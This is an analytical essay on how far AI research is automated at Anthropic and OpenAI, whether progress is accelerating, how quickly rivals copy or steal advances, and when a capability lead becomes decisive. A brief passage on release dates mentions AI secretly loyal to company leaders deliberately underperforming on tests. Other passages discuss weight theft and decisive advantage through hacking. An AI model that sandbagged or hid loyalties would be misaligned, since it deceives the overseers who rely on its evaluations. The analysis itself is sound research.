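Scarce compute would also make owning more chips a bigger advantage. In the production function, doubling a developer's chips doubles the ceiling on its research effort. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers with more compute have gained more from the same algorithms. A low σ would therefore reduce the lead a developer could gain by automating first, but increase the lead it could gain from having more chips.

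## How far has AI research been automated, and is progress speeding up?

The estimates of r and σ come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. By mid-2026 this was no longer true at the leading companies, two of which published figures on how much of the work AI does. The figures are strong evidence that automation has spread quickly, but weaker evidence about how fast AI itself is improving.

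### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code as of May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines of code that reached production and can be traced to Claude. Company leaders had quoted 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

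A later Anthropic measurement, which Chan and colleagues cite, covers research and development work in general. The share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is a much stricter standard, since code that Claude wrote while an engineer corrected it at every step counts towards the 80% but not the 26%.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that it met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time.

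People still provided most of the direction. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

The two companies also published more specific measurements:

| Measurement | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | It counts lines, whatever their value |
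| Anthropic research staff's estimates of their own output with AI | Median of 4 times, from 130 people in March 2026 | Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower |
| Claude's speed-up of code that trains a small model | 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | People set the goal and the score, and the starting code left a lot of room for improvement |
| How often Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone off course; where the researcher had chosen well, it was about 20% |
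| Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI | A record high in August 2026 | OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot |

AI did best when people had already defined what counted as success. In one Anthropic project, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

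### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

If AI does one part of a job much faster, the rest of the job limits the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When AI does a share f of the work, s times as fast as people would, the most it can speed up the whole is:

> speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI instantly did 26% of the work and people spread their time over the rest, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. If writing code took a quarter of researchers' time and AI instantly did 80% of it, their work would go 1.25 times as fast. Both calculations need the share of hours that people would otherwise have spent on the automated work, and lines of code are a poor substitute for hours. The work that people still do is already limiting the speed-up at Anthropic, where staff can't review code as quickly as Claude now writes it.

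The formula also assumes that AI does the same work people would have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, probably nobody would have spent four years on them, so the real saving was much smaller. METR (2026) surveyed AI use and asked about speed and value separately because people with AI tools take on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have considered worth doing. In October 2025 the safety research group Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of the extra code would have little value.

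Asking staff how much more they get done is more direct, but people are bad at judging this. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report, but a review by METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

Even a perfect measure of staff productivity wouldn't show how fast AI is progressing, because research also needs compute for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or roughly a 40-fold gain, which is eight times Redwood's figure.

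### How long a task can AI complete?

Tests on a fixed set of tasks avoid the problem of people changing what they work on. On METR's tasks, time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. Anthropic puts the horizon of Claude Opus 3, in March 2024, at about four minutes. By spring 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 170 hours in just under 14 months.

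The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

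A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Since the leading models are now well past 30 minutes, comparing recent doubling times with the earliest ones probably understates how much progress has sped up.

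METR also gave models tasks with no automatic score. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But people still mostly decide what is worth studying, and a long time horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of when that will change.

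### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

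The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks. It shows that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

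Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. Some of the most useful public data came from models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still interpret the data as a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Including the internal models makes that interpretation hard to defend.

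Under Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in a private version of that report, called it plausible that the speed-up was already larger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

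### More chips, new methods or automated research?

Epoch AI found that its capability index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI still did little of the research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

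METR thinks that factors other than AI also contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guesses AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the current pace. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

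That rules out one alternative explanation, but it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Even steady growth in compute adds to progress every year. Suppose, as Davidson and Houlden do, that software and compute each contributed half of past progress. If compute's contribution stayed the same while total progress became 1.9 times as fast, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast. If the stock of chips then stopped growing, only software's contribution would be left, and AI would progress 1.4 times as fast as it used to. The figure would be lower if some of the new software ideas depended on having more chips.

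OpenAI's record number of experiments is ambiguous in the same way, because its researchers had both better agents and more chips. What happened after the company restricted one of its models hints that chips were scarcer. In August OpenAI found signs that its newest model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and limited where researchers could run it. Within a week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

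### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues look for the point where AI can keep accelerating progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up is a different test, because a company could pass it through a one-time gain and then get no faster.

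The growth equation can be adapted to show the difference. Let ε (epsilon) be the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1%. Under full automation, with researchers in proportion to software efficiency, ε is 1. It is lower while people still do part of the work. Progress then accelerates without outside help if:

> ε · r > 1

If r is 1.2, ε has to be above 0.83 for progress to speed up without more staff or chips. If each doubling of software efficiency raises research effort by only 30%, ε is about 0.38, and progress would slow down as soon as the company stopped adding staff and chips, however fast it had been.

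Nobody outside the companies can calculate ε, and perhaps nobody inside can either. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's coauthors call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. Measuring it would require knowing how a developer divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. They describe their parameter estimates as a very loose first draft. They also discuss several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or compute and AI skills that improve research but don't carry over to anything else, though they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

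Chan and colleagues, citing the July paper, judge that productivity gains from automation had not reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's November finding makes the claim about newer systems more plausible, but it can't show how far they are from the threshold because it measures speed, not ε.

### Is the feedback loop too weak?

The futurist Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of other technologies. But Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to stop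 progress from slowing down.

The companies' own figures fit this view well. OpenAI's agents work three times as many hours as its researchers, and Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024. Yet the best estimate of the resulting speed-up is about twofold, and it covers only one company during a period when compute was also growing. Such a small speed-up from so much extra activity gives reason to doubt that the loop could keep going on a fixed stock of chips. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, remained agnostic because the argument depends on many assumptions.

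Naam's essay argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. That point has held up poorly, because METR found a near doubling at Anthropic less than six weeks later, though one doubling is still far from a runaway process. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but Naam disputes that it will.

A better reply is that the loop should strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. If the loop's strength is ε times r and needs to reach 1, a loop that is five times too weak has a strength of 0.2. With r at 1.2, ε is then about 0.17. In the standard model, full automation would raise ε to 1 and the loop's strength to 1.2, which is above the threshold. So Naam could be right about the loop in 2026 but wrong about what happens once AI does all the research.

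Naam doubts that AI progress would keep accelerating even if research were fully autonomous. Naam would be right only if r were below 1, or if a shortage of compute for experiments kept ε low even after people stopped contributing. We can't yet test either possibility with Anthropic's figures, because its AI completed only about a quarter of the work with little supervision in August.

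## Could rivals keep up with a leader whose research is automated?

The formula for the gap between two developers assumes that the follower copies nothing, but real followers copy all the time and can also pay to use the leader's AI. How far they would fall behind a leader with automated research therefore depends on whether copying could speed up as much as research.

### Could a follower use the leader's own AI?

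Suppose a leader's AI designs a better model, which then designs an even better one. The leader pays for every step. A rival with access to the newest model could use it to develop the next generation without having paid for the ones in between, spend the savings on chips, and perhaps finish first. If this fast-follower argument is right, automating research first may not secure a lead.

The growth equation supports part of this argument. A follower that rented the leader's model could match the leader's research effort while starting from worse software, so it would still have easier ideas to work on. If β is about 1 and both developers put in equal effort, a follower whose software is a tenth as efficient improves ten times as fast in percentage terms. That advantage shrinks as the follower catches up and disappears once the two are level. The argument gives good reason to expect rivals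 to draw level, but they would need something else, such as more chips, to overtake the leader.

It also assumes that the leader lets rivals use its best model. The leader could keep that model for its own research and sell weaker general models, specialised ones, or products that its AI has designed. It could also cap how much computing each customer uses. Automated researchers take a lot of computing to run, so a cap would stop a rival from renting millions of them. A contractual ban on building competing AI would be harder to enforce, because AI research looks much like other programming.

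A leader that withholds its model gives up sales that could pay for chips. It may also give up a technical advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and a model that only the leader's staff can use gets no feedback from customers.

One developer acting alone also can't shut followers out if another sells something nearly as good. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the Japanese company Sakana AI claims to match Anthropic's Mythos with a system that switches between publicly available models. But a government can cut off access to several models at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone.

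### How quickly do advances reach rivals?

Rivals learn a lot from a leader's publications and products, even when the leader explains little. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, in some cases with several times less training compute. Just knowing that something works can also persuade rivals to put serious effort into it.

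AI could help a follower work out the leader's methods faster, but the follower would still have to train a model. Epoch AI takes three months as a plausible length for a training run. Suppose copying a method takes seven months, including three for training. If AI did the other four months' work ten times as fast, copying would still take 3.4 months, about half as long as before. Followers could use efficiency gains to shorten their training runs, but the leader would have larger gains to use in the same way.

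A follower can also train its model on answers from a leader's model, a practice loosely called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this through millions of exchanges with Claude, spread across thousands of accounts. OpenAI, which has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, hides its models' full reasoning partly to make such training harder.

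Rationing would do little to prevent distillation. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, at which rate 4 billion would take 35 seconds. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would take 14 minutes. So a leader could prevent rivals from renting a huge research workforce and still supply enough text for them to imitate its model.

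Training on a leader's answers, known as distillation, helps a follower only to a limited extent. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. Smaller models also learn less from it. R1 correctly answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers got 62% and one with 1.5 billion got 34%. To reason well in many settings, a model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error, so the follower still needs its own training environments and chips. More capable AI could help a follower collect and filter answers faster, but the leader decides which of its models the follower can query.

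Staff who change jobs can bring methods that their former employer never published, including knowledge of what failed. This knowledge spreads only as fast as companies can hire, and AI wouldn't speed up hiring much. Both leaders and rivals gain from it. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but leading developers also recruit from smaller ones and from universities. Epoch AI estimates that early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Kokotajlo argued that if AI did nearly all the research, fewer people would know anything worth poaching them for.

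Theft could be much quicker. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in less than a day. A thief with enough chips could then run the leader's best model, even if the leader had never sold it. Theft is therefore the main weakness in the reply that leaders can keep their best models internal. The weights wouldn't contain the training code or the records of failed experiments, but the stolen model could help reconstruct them.

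More capable AI would help thieves find security holes and help leaders close them, but the leader would have the better AI. A thief would also have to keep stealing new versions or do its own research fast enough to keep up. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a copy stolen a month ago would be behind by ten months of progress at today's pace. If the thief had also stolen the research tools and had as many chips as the leader, it could continue the research itself and stay about a month behind.

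Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can have the model within hours. AI can't shorten that much further, though it could help users adapt the model. The more important delay is the time before somebody publishes a model comparable to the leader's. Companies change their minds about whether to publish. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg championed open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next one closed, at least at first. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek published R1. During an intelligence explosion, a follower would also have reason to stop publishing, because its model would help everyone behind it.

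### How far behind are followers now?

Most published measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. The best open-weight models mostly come from China, so these measurements are also a rough guide to how far China is behind the United States. Chinese companies also have closed models, but in April 2026 Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher in Epoch AI's data than a preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

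Researchers measure the lag in different ways. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time from when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time horizons.

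Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks hacking ability in particular, and its July estimate appears in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report another comparison of hacking ability.

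| Source and date | Models compared | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models | CAISI's set of benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models since January | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | CAISI's set of benchmarks | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open and closed models | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
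| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models | METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cybersecurity version of the Epoch index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 175 days |

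Raschka's two figures measure the lag on the days the weights were published. The lag then grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model, and for Kimi K3.1 Pro it had reached 93 days by 3 December. Moonshot had released that model in October, before it published the weights, so the lag between the two companies was shorter than 64 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

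The leading American developers are closer together. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Epoch index with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. Google released Argon to the public on 13 October, six weeks after Fable 5.1, which Raschka dates to 1 September. Google had caught up quickly, since its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 157 in early September.

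How far behind a follower appears can depend more on the test than on which follower is tested. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index of well-known benchmarks and puts the same model 3.4 months behind. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got about 91% on a public set of science questions. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%.

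*How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The private benchmarks are probably a better guide, because developers can train their models towards public tests. On that evidence, the usual figure of about four months is too low.

Individual lag estimates are also imprecise. The interval for Kimi K2.6 on the Epoch index ran from 148 to 159 points, which included both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

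A rival that is only months behind can still be much weaker in the abilities that matter most for power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the American leaders on important benchmarks (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). It was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure. But in a British and American study of hacking ability it scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three of AISI's new hacking tests.

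### Why release dates can mislead

All these measurements use the dates when companies released their models, but an explosion would depend on what they had internally. The real lag equals the measured lag plus the time the leader held back its model, minus the time the follower held back its own. For example, if the measured lag is four months, and the leader held back its model for four months and the follower for one, the real lag is seven months.

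Delays between training and release are common. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They estimate about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. Since the older delay was longer, they doubt that safety testing explains why open models now seem to catch up sooner. This is a reasonable argument about the trend, but the true lag could still be months longer than release dates suggest.

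The error could go the other way if followers also have unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks Chinese developers may well have very good systems that they haven't shown anyone. Outsiders can't easily check what either side has. In April 2025 Forethought warned that developers could hide how capable their internal models were, and that no rule required them to disclose it. AI secretly loyal to a company's leaders could even deliberately underperform on tests.

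Automated research would make release dates a worse guide to the size of the leader's advantage. If models improved every few weeks, a leader that took four months to prepare each release would always be selling a model several generations old. It might also gain more from using its best model for research than from selling it. The lag between the leader's public releases and its rivals' could then stay at four months, or even shrink, while the gap between their internal models grew.

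### Does the software leader have the most chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google alone owns roughly a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google.

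How much computing power each developer uses is harder to estimate. Epoch AI guesses that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, but significantly fewer than OpenAI. If these guesses are right, OpenAI had less than three times as much as Anthropic. Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips is unclear because, as Epoch AI notes, Google rents out many of them or uses them elsewhere in the company. Epoch AI's newer comparison of five leading developers also goes up to December 2025, but it combines research, training and serving customers, so it doesn't show how much each developer has for research alone.

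The developer with the best software doesn't seem to have the most chips. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index in December 2026, though Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI a year earlier and its supplier Google owns far more than either. A follower six weeks behind with twice the leader's compute would catch up six weeks after automating its own research if λ is 1, or after about six months if λ is 0.3. Google might catch up this way by giving DeepMind chips it now uses for other things, as far as its contracts allow.

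The leader could also rent more chips. If Google's 5 million chips are a quarter of the world's total, then OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used less than a fifth of that total. So even if no new chips were made during the explosion, a developer could get more by outbidding the others or persuading a government to intervene.

Chinese developers have much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. If a leader's research compute triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for experiments, a developer with a tenth as much has what the leader had about two years ago. Working alone, that developer should be roughly two years behind. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind on CAISI's tests. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute find new ideas faster than those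 with a lot, so copying more likely explains most of the difference.

Once the stock of chips stopped growing in a software-only explosion, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would never reach the amount the leader used to have. Without copying, each improvement would take it ten times as long as it took the leader if λ is 1, or twice as long if λ is 0.3. The follower would depend on copying even more than it does now, and the leader would have more reason than ever to prevent it.

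### Four months at ten times the pace

Today's lag doesn't settle whether rivals could keep up, because the same lag would mean a larger gap in capability if progress sped up. In Mozilla's figures, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so with open models 4.4 months behind, closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, closed models would be eight doublings ahead and could complete tasks 256 times as long. When open models could do an hour's work, closed models could do more than six working weeks' worth.

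People who expect rivals to keep up can point out that the lag has stayed at a few months while leaders have automated more and more of their work. Others can accept every measurement and still expect the leader to pull away, because progress hasn't yet been fast enough for a few months to matter. The two sides disagree about whether the lag would shrink as progress sped up. To keep the ratio at 1.74, followers would have to cut their lag from 4.4 months to 13 days.

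Open models have been catching up with leading closed models faster, but the pace of leading releases has increased even more. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI into eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. For reasoning models, it took 8.5 months. For AI agents, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2, so open models caught up 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. But the average time between leading releases fell from 120 days to 51, so releases came 2.4 times as often. In the reasoning era, open models took about as long to catch up as leading developers took to make two releases. In the agent era, they took as long as three or more.

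This suggests copying speeds up when research does, though by less. The evidence is thin because it covers only two changes of method and the newer releases may be smaller steps. Figures in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggest the same, since the lag on its index was slightly longer in 2026 than in October 2025.

The nearest follower matters more than the average one. If progress were ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, and Google's six-week lag would equal about 14 months. A leader could be far ahead of every open-weight developer and still have a much closer, well-funded American rival, possibly with more chips than the leader has.

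## When would a capability gap become a decisive lead?

A capability gap becomes decisive only if better AI gives the leader an advantage in some contest that matters, such as hacking, war or economic growth. The gap also has to last long enough for the leader to use that advantage.

A software-only explosion could easily fail the second condition, because followers catch up once the leader runs out of improvements. In the example with a three-month lag and a 512-fold limit, the leader's software is more than ten times as efficient as the follower's for only about a month. That might be long enough to break into a rival's computers. A leader with twice as many chips would have 17 months, but even that is short for rebuilding an army or an economy.

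### What would the leader have to build?

The contests differ mainly in how much physical building and testing they need. The times below are rough judgements.

| Contest | Building | Testing | Time needed to use better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Almost none, because the computers already exist | Trying attacks on copies of the target's software | Possibly days or weeks |
| Military technology | Weapons, and often the factories to make them | Field trials, training, and fitting new systems to old ones | Months for cheap drones, years for most other weapons |
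| Economic growth | Robots, machinery, mines and power stations | Production runs that reveal faults | Years, unless new technology makes building much faster |

Hacking suits a short lead best, but it may not be decisive by itself. Hackers can steal designs, shut down services and damage equipment, but they can't occupy a country. Some targets are also hard to reach. In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's article on outgrowing the world, Davidson pointed out that the most important chip companies keep secrets on machines with no internet connection, and in their employees' heads.

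### How long do armed forces take to use new AI?

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of three to six months over China is "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that soldiers can trust. Battlefield AI needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who is responsible, and connections to equipment that wasn't designed for it. Most military AI also depends on an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

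If fielding AI is the slow step, a side with slightly worse AI could still gain the advantage by fielding it faster. Grossman (2026) argues that armed forces should compete over the whole process of collecting data, building models and putting them into military systems. The Modern War Institute argues that AI ideas spread too freely for anyone to hoard them, so the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power, talent and organisation to field them fastest.

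The developer with the best model may not have an army. Anthropic was the first company to put leading models on the US government's classified networks, but it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Such a company would have to settle its dispute with the government, or act without it, before its lead could have any military effect.

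These delays could shrink, though. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, describe how the war in Ukraine pushed production of small attack drones above 2 million a year, starting from workshops rather than conventional factories. Much of the peacetime delay comes from procurement rules and caution, which a government could drop in an emergency. Very capable AI could also write the software that connects new systems to old ones, and test designs in simulation. Getting parts, running field trials and making political decisions would still take time.

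### How fast could factories and economies grow?

A leader that wanted to outproduce its rivals would need factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if spending were unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the US takes six to ten months. Production is also limited by the supply of parts. The world makes enough precision gears each year for about 500,000 humanoid robots, roughly 30 times as many robots as were produced in 2025.

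If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion, so one directed by superintelligent AI could be faster. But at the pace they estimate, a lead of a few months would end before the first new factories had produced much.

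*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast a whole economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work using today's production methods. It uses US data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each needs. If the economy reinvested everything it could, it would double in about 1.2 years with factories running around the clock, or nine months with no downtime at all. These figures allow for construction delays and costlier mining. Household consumption would slow growth further.

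An existing economy couldn't reach that pace immediately, because it makes too many services and consumer goods and too little machinery. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would account for about 17% of output, compared with 1% in the US now. The essay estimates that the transition would take several years. This estimate leaves out technological progress beyond automation, which could shorten the transition.

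A leader could also start with human workers instead of waiting for robots. *The industrial explosion* guesses that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing people. Workers would become twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. This is the quickest route to a large industrial advantage, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside any one country, and factory owners and governments elsewhere would want a share of the gains.

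### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

RAND's model of decisive economic advantage (2026) follows, over 20 years, a leader and a follower, which could be countries or groups of countries. It tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI. The extra income this generates pays for more hardware.

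A simplified version leaves out hardware limits and describes what happens after the initial head start has ended:

> yearly change in x = a·x + b·z
>
> yearly change in z = c·x − d·z

Here x is the technology gap and z is the gap in use, both measured as logarithms. The parameter b is how much the leader learns from wider use, c is how much use widens as technology improves, and d is how quickly the follower catches up in use. The most important input is a. If a is negative, copying tends to close the technology gap, but if it is positive, the gap grows faster the larger it gets, as in an intelligence explosion.

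The gaps always grow if a is positive. They also grow if a is negative, as long as b times c is larger than d times the size of a. For example, if copying closes both gaps at a rate of 0.2 a year, d times the size of a is 0.04. The gaps then grow if b and c are both 0.9, because their product is 0.81, but the follower catches up if both are 0.1, because their product is only 0.01. So a leader could pull away without an intelligence explosion if using AI improved it quickly enough.

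RAND ran 4,000 combinations of inputs, drawn at random from wide ranges. It counted how many produced a 100-fold gap in income per person within 20 years that was still growing. The result depended on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded to higher productivity:

| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
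|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The follower caught up in about a fifth of all runs. In the rest, the gap kept growing but stayed below 100-fold, and at year 20 the leader's income averaged only about 30% more than the follower's.

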